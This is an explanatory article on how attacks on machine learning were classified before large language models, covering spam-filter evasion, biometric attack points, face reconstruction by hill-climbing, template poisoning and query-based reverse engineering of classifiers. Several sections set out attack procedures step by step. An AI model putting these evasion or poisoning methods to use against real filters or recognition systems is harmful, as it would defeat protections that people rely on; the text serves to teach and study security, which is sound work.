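# How Attacks on Machine Learning Were Classified Before Large Language Models

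## Learning systems, their errors and the language of threats

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on computer systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Attackers may pad an advertisement with harmless words to get it past a spam filter, or plant false examples in the data a system learns from. From 2001, researchers in biometrics (the recognition of people by fingerprints, faces and other bodily traits), spam filtering, intrusion detection and later deep learning drew up schemes for classifying these attacks. Some of their terms, such as "poisoning" and "evasion", are still used in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that also covers chatbots.

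### How a spam filter learns

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class by a rule learned from examples. Spam filters were among the first classifiers that people attacked every day. In 2000, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues collected 2,893 emails for an early filter, described in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*: 2,412 messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that the first author had received. Each message was labeled as spam or legitimate. Linguists' mail is narrower in topic than most people's, as the researchers admitted, but publishing a private inbox would expose its owner.

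The program turns each message into a list of numbers, the features. Here each feature stood for one word and was 1 if the word occurred in the message and 0 if it did not, which discarded word order and layout. The researchers kept the 50 to 700 words whose presence gave the most information about the class. A feature can be useful even if a person would not think of it. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Graham (2002) trained a filter on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages of his own and found that "ff0000", the web code for bright red, was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term.

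Training a filter of this type mostly means counting the share of spam and the share of legitimate mail in which each word occurs. The filter then computes the features of new, unlabelled messages and uses these figures to classify them. Researchers estimate how well it will do by testing it on mail that was not used in training. Androutsopoulos and colleagues cut their collection into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek set a harder test by training on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before 1 May 2004 and testing on 10,000 that different users received in the first eight days of that month.

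Attackers have different opportunities during training and use. Anyone can send mail to a trained filter, but to change what the filter has learned, an attacker must get messages into its training data. This is easier when the filter retrains regularly on incoming mail.

### Scoring a message

The filter of 2000 used a method called naive Bayes. It treats words as independent of one another once the class is known. That is false of real language, where "credit" and "card" tend to come together, but it makes the arithmetic easy, and the method works better than the assumption deserves. The filter starts from the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by a ratio for each feature. With logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

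score = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

Each term under the summation sign is the log-odds of one feature, positive if its value is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in legitimate mail. Suppose a filter tracks only three words, with these invented frequencies:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Log-odds if present |
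|---|---|---|---|
| click | 30% | 1.5% | ln 20 = +3.00 |
| free | 40% | 4% | ln 10 = +2.30 |
| meeting | 3% | 18% | ln (1/6) = −1.79 |

The linguists' collection had 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, which gives a starting value of ln (481/2,412), or −1.61. A message with all three words scores about 1.9, which means the odds that it is spam are between six and seven to one. If the sender leaves out "meeting", the score rises to about 3.85, or odds of 47 to one. The word's absence itself adds 0.17 to the score, because "meeting" is more common in legitimate mail than in spam. The filter blocks the message if its score is above a threshold.

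### What the two errors cost

A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful input that it passes as harmless. For a given set of learned weights, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering a spam filter's threshold, for example, blocks more spam but also more real mail.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues derived the threshold from how much worse it is to block a legitimate message than to let spam through. If it is λ times as bad, the filter should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed λ, which means a score above ln λ. They tried three values of λ. At λ = 1 (threshold 0), the two errors are equally bad. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a companion paper by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, matches this value to a filter that only marks suspicious mail and leaves it in the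 inbox. At λ = 9 (threshold 2.20), the filter returns a blocked message and asks the sender to resend it to a private address. At λ = 999 (threshold 6.91), it deletes blocked mail. The three-word message above scores 1.9, so it counts as spam at λ = 1 but gets through at the other two values. Without the word "meeting", it would also count as spam at λ = 9, so a single innocent word can change whether a message is blocked.

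On the linguists' mail, the best version at λ = 1 caught 83% of the spam, and 99.5% of what it blocked was spam. At λ = 999 it caught 63% and blocked nothing legitimate, but only with exactly 300 features. With any other number the researchers tried, using no filter would have been better, because one lost legitimate message counts as much as 999 missed spam messages, and the whole collection held only 481 spam messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not viable for deleting mail without some further safety net.

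The harm from these errors falls on the user, and researchers have mostly guessed at its size. Graham thought losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam message. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, objected that only the person who reads the mail can know how much harm a mistake would do, and wanted filters tested over a range of values. Lowd and Meek allowed their filters a false positive rate of 10%, partly because the volunteers who labeled the mail made mistakes and disagreed about what spam is. Error rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable.

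### When new data stop resembling the old

Counting words in old mail is useful only if new mail is similar. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the training data and the data seen in use come from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, a learner that makes few errors on its training examples should also make few on new ones.

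The assumption fails for mail even when nobody is trying to fool a filter. Fawcett cites a user whose daily share of spam varied between 32% and 90% within one month. In the formula above, that change alone would move the correct starting value from −0.75 to +2.20, a shift about as large as the contribution of the word "click". The topics of spam also change. In April 2003, many spam messages advertised playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted", and when the campaign ended, its vocabulary lost most of its value as evidence. Researchers call such changes concept drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the filter on recent data.

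An adversary changes the data in response to the classifier. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argue that learners built for concept drift do not solve this problem, because they allow the data to change over time but not in a way that depends on the classifier. The card sellers had a new product to advertise, whereas a spammer who writes "v.ia.g.ra" is selling the same product and trying to get around a filter, and will try a different trick when the filter improves. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three marks of adversarial drift: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the classifier in use, and its purpose is to make that classifier fail. They add that an attacker can also learn to evade a drift monitor.

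Retraining still helps against some of this. Graham pointed out that once a filter has seen a disguised spelling, that spelling is stronger evidence of spam than the ordinary word, because no honest sender uses it. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining made their attacks less effective. But Sethi and Kantardzic's description covers only attacks on a classifier in use. Barreno and colleagues also consider attackers who control part of the training data. Retraining, the usual response to drift, is risky against these attackers because each round gives them another chance to add false examples.

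### Threat models and security goals

Whether a filter is secure depends on who is attacking it, so security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Barreno and colleagues contrast a virus writer, who wants a detector to miss the virus (a false negative), with a dishonest merchant, who wants a network filter to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders (a false positive). They assume the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data. They are more cautious about the attacker's abilities, since an attacker may get messages into the training set but have no say over their labels if people label them by hand. When unsure, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker, as is common in computer security.

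Small differences in a threat model can decide whether a defence works. Lowd and Meek distinguish spammers who must guess which words a filter treats as signs of legitimate mail from those who can send it test messages and see what gets through. Graham asked how well spammers would do if they knew exactly how his filter worked, and part of his answer was that every user should have a filter trained on their own mail. "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost as a password for reaching him, because his friends used the word and spammers did not. A personal filter protects against a spammer writing to millions of strangers, but it does little against someone who has read Graham's essay and wants to reach him.

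Researchers classified what an attack damages using a division borrowed from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described three kinds of unauthorised action already familiar to specialists: releasing information, modifying it, and denying its use. The corresponding goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, often called the security triad. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) uses the same three goals. It defines confidentiality as preserving restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as a disruption of access or use.

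These security terms fit classifiers only loosely. Barreno and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack in which hostile inputs get through as false negatives, and an availability violation as one in which the system blocks so many harmless inputs that it stops being useful. Spam that gets past a filter has not modified any stored record, so the meaning of "integrity" has shifted somewhat towards the correctness of the filter's decisions. Their two goals omit confidentiality, although a trained model may reveal something about its training data.

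### What a taxonomy of attacks is for

The first use of a taxonomy is to provide a common vocabulary. Barreno and colleagues offered theirs as a shared language for work on secure learning, and NIST (2025) gives the same purpose for its own. Researchers need a shared language because the same term can have different meanings. In the Berkeley group's papers, a "targeted" attack aims at particular inputs, while in deep learning the word usually means an attack aimed at a chosen wrong output. Two papers can therefore both report successful targeted attacks but have measured different things.

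A taxonomy also serves as a checklist. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because the designer must show that every possible threat has been anticipated. A list of attack classes cannot guarantee this, but testing a system against each class and strengthening it where it fails is more reliable than waiting for whatever attack somebody happens to think of.

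The third use is to find attacks that nobody has tried. Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three independent axes (whether the attacker influences training, which kind of error results, and how narrowly the attack aims). Each axis has two options, which gives eight combinations. Researchers can experiment with a combination that has no published example, and the group used the scheme to design attacks on SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter. This method can only find attacks that the axes can describe. For example, someone who studies a classifier's answers to learn whose records were in its training data causes neither of the two errors on the second axis, so combining the options would not have produced that attack.

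The early schemes came from small research groups. Ratha, Connell and Bolle worked on fingerprint recognition at IBM, Barreno and later Huang belonged to the Berkeley group, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli studied pattern recognition at the University of Cagliari. Papernot and colleagues extended threat models to deep networks. From 2019, organisations also produced schemes, including Microsoft, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (a small research institute), MITRE (a non-profit that does research for the US government) and OWASP (a software-security foundation).

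| Date | Source | Scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Ratha, Connell and Bolle | Eight attack points in a biometric system |
| 2004 | Dalvi and colleagues | Classification as a game between classifier and adversary |
| 2006 | Barreno and colleagues | First version of the Berkeley taxonomy |
| 2010 | Barreno and colleagues | Extended Berkeley taxonomy, with a game and cost model |
| 2011 | Huang and colleagues | Berkeley taxonomy with privacy violations added |
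| 2014 | Biggio, Fumera and Roli | Attacker model for testing the security of classifiers |
| 2016 | Papernot and colleagues | Threat models for deep networks, by goal and knowledge |
| 2018 | Biggio and Roli | Attacks by goal and by access to training or test data |
| 2019 | Microsoft | Intentional and unintentional failures of machine learning |
| January 2020 | Berryville Institute | Risks by component of a machine learning system |
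| October 2020 | Microsoft and MITRE | Adversarial ML Threat Matrix |
| 2023 | OWASP | Top ten risks for language-model applications |
| January 2024 | NIST | Taxonomy for predictive and generative AI |
| March 2025 | NIST | Revised taxonomy for predictive and generative AI |

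## Attack points in biometric recognition systems

The earliest of these schemes sorts attacks by where the attacker gets into the system. In *An Analysis of Minutiae Matching Strength*, Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001) considered unattended uses such as online shopping, where no one supervises the customer's fingerprint scan. They outlined the weak points of a biometric system and calculated the strength of one fingerprint matching method.

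### The path of a fingerprint

When a user enrols in a fingerprint system, a sensor takes an image of the finger, and a program called the feature extractor reduces it to a list of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. The system stores this list as the user's template. When someone later claims to be that user, the sensor and extractor produce a new list, and a matcher compares it with the template. Skin stretches, so two prints of one finger are never exactly alike, and the matcher can only score how similar they are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system accepts the person and signals the application, such as a door lock or a bank's website.

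Like a spam filter, the matcher can err in two ways, by accepting an impostor or by turning away the real user.

An attacker can interfere with each component and each connection between components, which gives eight attack points:

| Point | Place | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Pressing a fake finger on the scanner |
| 2 | Channel from sensor to feature extractor | Sending in an old recording of the user's print |
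| 3 | Feature extractor | Installing a program that outputs minutiae of the attacker's choice |
| 4 | Channel from feature extractor to matcher | Replacing the minutiae on the way |
| 5 | Matcher | Installing a program that outputs a high score |
| 6 | Template store | Altering or replacing a stored template |
| 7 | Channel from template store to matcher | Changing the template on the way |
| 8 | Channel from matcher to application | Turning a rejection into an acceptance |

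The division helps engineers because different points need different defences. In *Biometrics 101*, a report by the same IBM group, Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002) thought that traditional security technology could protect the stored templates. Recordings sent in at points 2 and 4 need a different defence, such as a voice system that asks the speaker to read out a new phrase each time. The report also extended the list to eleven points, adding, among others, the application itself and the enrolment process, where a dishonest supervisor could register an invented or stolen identity.

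### A fake finger at the sensor

An attacker at point 1 needs no access to the system's software or cables. A typical method is to take a mould of the victim's finger, cast a copy in a soft material and press the copy on the scanner. Every later component then works correctly on a false input. Encrypting the channels does not help, because the fake enters before there is any data to encrypt. The defence has to be at the sensor, and by 2002 some scanners were already meant to reject fake or dead fingers. Bolle and colleagues nevertheless considered fake or previously captured biometrics the greatest threat to these systems.

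Fooling a recognition system with a fake fingerprint is one of the oldest attacks in adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, dates the first major work to the spam-filter papers of 2004 but notes that Matsumoto and colleagues had already fooled recognition systems with fingerprints made of a plastic-like material.

### Climbing the match score

An attacker without a copy of the victim's finger or face may be able to construct one using match scores. In hill-climbing, the attacker submits a guess, makes small changes to it and keeps those that raise the score. The scores help the attacker because they show how close each guess is, whereas a password check shows only whether the password is right.

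Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, used this difference to reconstruct faces. At the time, vendors claimed that nobody could recreate an image from a template, so organisations treated templates as data that did not identify anyone. Adler's program had a collection of photographs of other people and could send images to a face recognition server, which returned their match scores against the target. It worked as follows:

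1. From the photographs, compute a set of eigenfaces, which are patterns of light and dark that can be added in different amounts to approximate any face.
2. Compare the photographs with the target and start from the one with the best score.
3. Take one eigenface, add it to the current image in several different amounts, and keep the version with the best score.
4. Repeat with other eigenfaces until the score stops improving.

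The program settled after about 2,500 rounds. In a representative run, the score rose from 0.72, which indicated very dissimilar people, to 0.94, which indicated a very probable match. The eyebrows, nose and mouth came to resemble the target's, but the hair, ears and width of the face hardly changed, probably because the template did not record them. The resulting image could therefore fool the matcher and help a person recognise the target. Encrypting the template would not have prevented this, since the program never read the template. Researchers later used the term "model inversion" for similar reconstructions from the outputs of other trained models.

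An industry group, the BioAPI Consortium, had recommended that systems report only rounded scores, so that small changes to an image would usually leave the score unchanged. Adler (2004), in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data*, showed that an attacker could still detect small improvements. For example, if a system drops everything after the decimal point and the true score is 7.3, an improvement of 0.05 leaves the reported score at 7. But the attacker can add noise to one corner of the image until the true score falls to 6.99 and the reported score to 6. The same improvement in the opposite corner now brings the reported score back to 7. The attacker then removes the noise and keeps the improvement.

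Adler tested this on five faces with commercial software at three levels of rounding. Each run took 135,000 comparisons and about two hours on a desktop computer. Adler converted the scores into the probability that two images show the same person. The probability rose from 0.229 to 0.998 with practically no rounding and to 0.978 with the coarsest rounding. Rounding offered some protection, since the image made under the coarsest rounding would have failed against a system that accepts 1% of impostors, but it also made the scores less useful to legitimate applications.

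Hill-climbing on fingerprints can work directly on minutiae, at point 4. In *Hill-Climbing and Brute-Force Attacks on Biometric Systems*, Martinez-Diaz, Fierrez-Aguilar and colleagues (2006) attacked the templates of 150 fingers on two systems, a software package from NIST and a prototype smart card that did the matching itself. They counted an attack as successful only if it took fewer attempts than trying other people's real fingerprints until one was accepted, which would take about 1,000 attempts on the NIST software and 640 on the card. An attack modelled on earlier work succeeded against only 2 of the 150 fingers on the NIST software. When the researchers kept all minutiae inside the area where real ones usually lie and made only the kinds of change that had raised scores most often, the attack succeeded against 40 fingers, or 143 if the attacker could make 5,000 attempts. On the card,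 the best version succeeded against 123. These best figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the attack on the same fingers they attacked.

All these attacks need many attempts, so a system that locks an account after a few failures would stop them unless the attacker has a copy of the template and matcher to experiment on. Another defence is to withhold the score and return only "accepted" or "rejected". Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) took up the still-open question of how much protection this gives.

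### Corrupting a template that updates itself

As a person ages, their face slowly stops resembling the template stored at enrolment. Some systems therefore update the template during use with any new image that matches it very closely. Because the system learns from this unlabelled data, an attacker can make it learn the wrong face.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), studied poisoning in a simple face recognition system. The template was the average of n enrolled images, each represented as a point in feature space, with the numbers the matcher receives as its coordinates. The system accepted a new image if it was close enough to the average, and updated the template with it if it was closer still, within a distance d. The update moved the average towards the new image by 1/n of the distance between them.

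The attacker wants to shift the victim's template to the attacker's own face, which lies at a distance D. Presenting that face immediately would fail because it is too far away. So the attacker computes an image on the line between the two faces, at exactly distance d from the current average, prints it and holds it up to the camera. The average moves a little, and the attacker computes the next image from the new position. Once the template is close enough, the system will accept the attacker's real face.

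How long this takes depends on the update rule. If n stays fixed, every fake moves the average by d/n. If n grows with each update, later fakes have less and less effect. The minimum number of fakes is:

fixed n: n × D/d

growing n: n × (e^(D/d) − 1)

(The published formulas use the update threshold in place of d, apparently by mistake.) If n = 10 and the attacker's face is at a distance of 2d, the attacker needs 20 fakes to defeat the fixed rule and at least 64 to defeat the growing rule. The fixed rule is easier to corrupt for the same reason that it adapts better to an ageing face.

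To test the attack, the researchers photographed 40 people 60 times each, in two sessions about two weeks apart, and simulated all 1,560 pairings of an attacker with a victim. Before the attack, the system accepted about 1% of impostors' images for most victims. Under the fixed rule, it accepted 10% to 20% of the attacker's own images after 5 fakes and close to 50% for most victims after 10. Most attacks had replaced the template completely after 10 to 20 fakes. Victims would have had little reason to complain early on, since the system recognised them about as often after 5 fakes as before. After 10, it rejected most of them noticeably more often.

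The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the features, the template, the update rule and both thresholds, and the victim never used the system during the attack. The system was also weak, recognising several of its genuine users less than half the time. But its threshold for updates was so strict that most people's templates never updated in normal use, and the computed fakes still passed it. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) showed that the attack could also work with several templates per person, other matchers and a less well-informed attacker. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) reported a success rate of around 15% when the attacker could not see inside the system and prepared the fakes on a substitute model. Its proposed defence, which checks for updates that keep moving a template in the same direction, detected over 99% of attacks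 after two fakes.

### What the location of an attack leaves out

The eight points cover components, channels and storage well, but they do not describe what an attacker wants. Attacks on the template database, for example, share a location but can have different goals. Bolle and colleagues noted that someone who alters the database may be trying to let in an impostor, lock out a real user or remove a known terrorist from a watch list. Someone who only reads it violates its members' privacy.

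The attack points also don't describe what the attacker knows or can observe. Adler needed only a stream of match scores, whereas the template-poisoning attack of 2012 assumed complete knowledge of the system. Hill-climbing is also hard to place on the diagram because it depends on both sending inputs and reading the scores that come back. The 2002 report listed it under "other attacks", along with following a legitimate user through a door.

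The 2002 report also omits attacks on learning. It mentions that a matcher's accuracy depends on its training data, yet none of its eleven points is an attack on that data. This omission matters for template poisoning, in which an attacker presents fakes at the sensor (point 1) and the system's own update rule uses them to corrupt the stored template (point 6). Nobody breaks into the template store, so protecting it against intruders would not prevent the attack.

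Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, re-examined the biometric attacks using a framework from adversarial machine learning that starts from the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Russu, who co-wrote that review, sorted the attacks into evasion, poisoning and privacy violations in the thesis *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017). Using a fake finger is evasion, because it changes the system's input but not its templates or matcher. Slowly corrupting a template is poisoning. Hill-climbing can be evasion or a privacy violation, depending on whether the attacker wants to get in or to learn what the victim looks like.

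The new categories supplemented the old ones, and Russu still lists the attack point and component for each technique. The new categories also suggested attacks and defences that a diagram of components would not. The 2015 review gives two examples. In the first, the attacker computes a more effective fake face from several photographs of the victim. The second is a defence against template poisoning, in which the system compares the current template with one from several updates earlier and restores the old version if the template has changed too much. This defence could discard genuine updates for a user whose appearance changes quickly.

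The idea of attack points remains in ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard on presentation attacks. "Presentation attack" is the modern name for an attack at the sensor. According to *Bypassing Biometric Screening*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2023 edition of the standard's first part identifies the different routes someone could use to attack a biometric system. The article describes a Europol report that covers only one of these routes, the presentation attack, for fingerprints, faces, irises and voices.

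The distinction between the sensor (point 1) and the channel behind it (point 2) still matters for newer attacks. *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach* considers small digital changes to a fingerprint image that make a fake-finger detector misjudge it. Making such changes normally requires access to the channel, which is hard to get. Researchers have since built the changes into physical fakes, which an attacker can present to the sensor.

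## Spam filtering as a game between classifier and adversary

Spammers have an easier job than fingerprint forgers because they only have to change some words and resend the message. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) argues that spammers can get past a Bayesian filter, which scores words as naive Bayes does, only by adding more words that count as good or using fewer that count as bad. Spammers were already trying both. *Novelty, Trends and Questions* (Graham-Cumming, 2004) examined 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found some kind of trickery in 80% of them. A popular trick was to write friendly sentences in white on a white background, where a filter would read them but the recipient would not.

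### One filter trained to beat another

At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming explained how to beat POPFile, the Bayesian spam filter he had written. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also put a web bug in each message. A web bug is a remote image that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when the recipient opens the message, so the sender learns that it arrived. Whenever a message got through, he trained another Bayesian filter on the words he had added. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

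Graham-Cumming called an attack without feedback passive and an attack with feedback active. The active attack fails if the mail program blocks remote images. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, was glad that Microsoft had just made blocking the default in Outlook Express for mail from strangers. But spammers could find good words in other ways. In *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) collected uncommon words from web pages around his own email address and reported that his filter associated about 40% of them only with legitimate mail. A personal vocabulary is therefore weaker protection for someone who publishes a lot.

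Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought 10,000 test messages were too many for one victim but might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. They also sorted spammers' tricks into an early taxonomy. Tokenization attacks split up words that indicate spam, and obfuscation hides them in another encoding. Statistical attacks add words to change the message's score. These attacks are weak if the words are random and strong if the spammer chooses them by an educated guess or from feedback.

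Wittel and Wu made 1,000 random variations of a short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. SpamBayes passed 943 as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, caught them all. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test messages, which had very little of the header information filters normally use. By 2004, researchers knew that adding words sometimes worked, but they had no general way to measure how much a given filter could withstand.

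### What each player stands to gain

Dalvi and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier chooses a rule for labelling messages. The adversary may alter malicious messages, but not legitimate ones, before they reach the classifier. Each outcome has a value, or utility, for each player. Every change to a message reduces the adversary's total utility, and measuring a feature may reduce the classifier's. Measurement takes almost no resources in spam filtering but considerable resources in counter-terrorism, where gathering a piece of information can take many staff.

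The experiments used these utilities:

| Outcome | Classifier | Spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks spam | 1 | 0 |
| Lets spam through | −1 | 20 |
| Lets legitimate mail through | 1 | 0 |
| Blocks legitimate mail | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

These utilities set the filter's threshold, as λ did for the 2000 filter. At the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter blocks a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to one.

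Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if each possible change to a message either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible. But they considered it hopeless to calculate an equilibrium in general. With 50 yes-or-no features there are 2^50 possible messages, and a classifier may label each one either way, so there are 2^(2^50) possible classifiers. An equilibrium also requires an opponent who plays perfectly, which real spammers do not. The researchers therefore studied a more realistic sequence in which the classifier learns from untouched mail, the adversary finds the best attack on the classifier, and the classifier adapts to that attack.

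### The cheapest disguise

The gap is the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold. To get through, the spammer must lower the score by at least that much, and wants to do so as cheaply as possible. Dalvi and colleagues call the result the minimum cost camouflage. It is the solution to an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each possible change is either made in full or left out:

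minimise: Σ cost of each change made

subject to: Σ reduction in score from each change made ≥ gap

The three-word filter described earlier is a small example in which each feature can take only one new value. A message with "click" and "free" but not "meeting" scored 3.85, so with a threshold of 0 the gap is 3.85. The costs below are invented, on the assumption that removing a word from the sales pitch hurts the spammer more than adding an irrelevant one.

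| Change | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Reduction in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "click" | +3.00 | −0.34 | 3.34 | 7 |
| Remove "free" | +2.30 | −0.47 | 2.77 | 6 |
| Add "meeting" | +0.17 | −1.79 | 1.96 | 1 |

No single change closes the gap. A spammer who always picks the largest reduction per unit of cost would add "meeting" and then remove "click", for a total cost of 8. Adding "meeting" and removing "free" also closes the gap, but costs only 7. The spammer makes these two changes if getting through is worth 20, but not if it is worth only 5, because disguising the message would then cost more than it gains.

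This resembles the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Both problems are NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues made the spammer's problem more manageable by rounding the log-odds to whole units. A program can then go through the features one at a time and record the easiest way to lower the score by one unit, two units and so on, up to the gap. If the spammer can only add words and all are equally easy to add, the problem is simpler still, because the best plan is to start with the words that lower the score most.

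### The classifier's reply

The classifier now asks which original spam messages the adversary would have turned into the message it has received. It adds up their probabilities:

P(message received | spam) = Σ P(original | spam), over all originals that the adversary would turn into this message

The corresponding figure for legitimate mail stays the same, because the adversary cannot alter it.

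Suppose a message in the example contains "click" and "meeting" but not "free". The original filter calculates odds of about 2.4 to one that it is legitimate. But the lowest-cost disguise for every spam message containing "click" produces this same combination. The combination therefore rises from 0.54% to 30% of spam, while it appears in only 0.26% of legitimate mail. The odds are now about 23 to one that the message is spam, and the adversary-aware filter blocks it.

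The same reasoning can reduce false positives. A message with "click" and "free" but not "meeting" looks like obvious spam, but a spammer playing the best strategy would have disguised it, so the new filter classifies it as legitimate. This is also a weakness, because a spammer who sent the message unaltered would get through.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on the linguists' mail, with its 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters' worth of words, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. At the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

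| What the spammer did | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Added words, each at the same cost | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, at a cost per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words defeated naive Bayes completely, but the adversary-aware filter, which anticipated the attack, prevented nearly all of the damage. It blocked one legitimate message in the synonym test and none in the other two, whereas naive Bayes blocked two in each. Synonyms were less useful to the spammer because most words have few of them, but they were also harder for the adversary-aware filter to counter. The filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, so the tests did not measure how well it would do against a spammer who had other costs or knew about the filter.

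The researchers also ran the game for many rounds with the spammer adding words to messages. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and attacked that model, and the filter then adapted. The game never settled, and the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values. Once the spammer had used a set of good words heavily, they stopped counting as good, so the spammer dropped them. When the words became rare in spam, they counted as good again, and the spammer went back to them.

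### Attacking a filter without knowing its weights

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knows all of the other's costs and utilities, and that the adversary also knows the filter's learned probabilities. They conceded that this was unlikely in practice but thought each side could make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered the assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could achieve by experiment.

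Their attacker can make membership queries, which means submitting any message and learning only whether the filter blocks it. The attacker also starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and knows which features the filter uses. The ideal spam message makes the best sales pitch, and the cost of any other message depends on how far it departs from that ideal:

cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

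Here b is the ideal message, x is the altered one, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter passes.

Lowd and Meek call the task of finding such a message adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A type of classifier is ACRE learnable if an attacker can always find a message of minimal cost with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the classifier's description. If the attacker can only guarantee a cost within a factor k of the minimum, it is ACRE k-learnable. The attacker only needs a good enough message, whereas what researchers now call model extraction aims for an accurate copy of the whole classifier.

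Some classifiers resist this attack. If a filter passes only two messages out of an enormous number, and the attacker starts with the one less useful to them, they can find the better one only by a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. But such a filter would be useless for mail. Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear classifiers such as naive Bayes, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

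If the features are continuous numbers, the attack gets as close to the minimal cost as the attacker likes:

1. Start from the blocked message and change its features one at a time to match the passed message, until the filter's answer changes.
2. Adjust the feature that caused the change until the message is just barely on the passing side of the threshold.
3. Change each of the other features in turn and measure how far it must move to alter the answer. A short distance means a large weight.
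4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, until the filter passes it.

One feature is enough because it can move as far as necessary, and every other feature would give less reduction for the same cost.

This does not work for features that record only whether a word is present, since adding "meeting" twice is no better than adding it once. Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word can affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, so it may be impractical in the worst case. If all changes count equally, an attacker can still find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from the legitimate message, treating it as the ideal spam message with many changes. It then undoes every change that is not needed to get past the filter, and replaces two changes with a single new one wherever the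 result still passes. It stops when neither step is possible. No solution with fewer than half as many changes can then exist, because at least one of its changes would help more than two of the current ones, and the method would have found that swap.

Lowd and Meek tried this on filters trained on their Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. Besides naive Bayes they used a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. The attacker could use either 23,000 dictionary words or only 1,000 common ones. The researchers ran each combination 1,000 times:

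| Filter | Words available | Median number of changes | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 10,000 |

In over half of the runs, the cost was within 17% of the minimum, and it was never more than 50% above the minimum, which is much better than the theory guarantees. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attack failed at the start because swapping words between the two messages never changed the filter's answer. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could usually solve this by starting from a different pair of messages.

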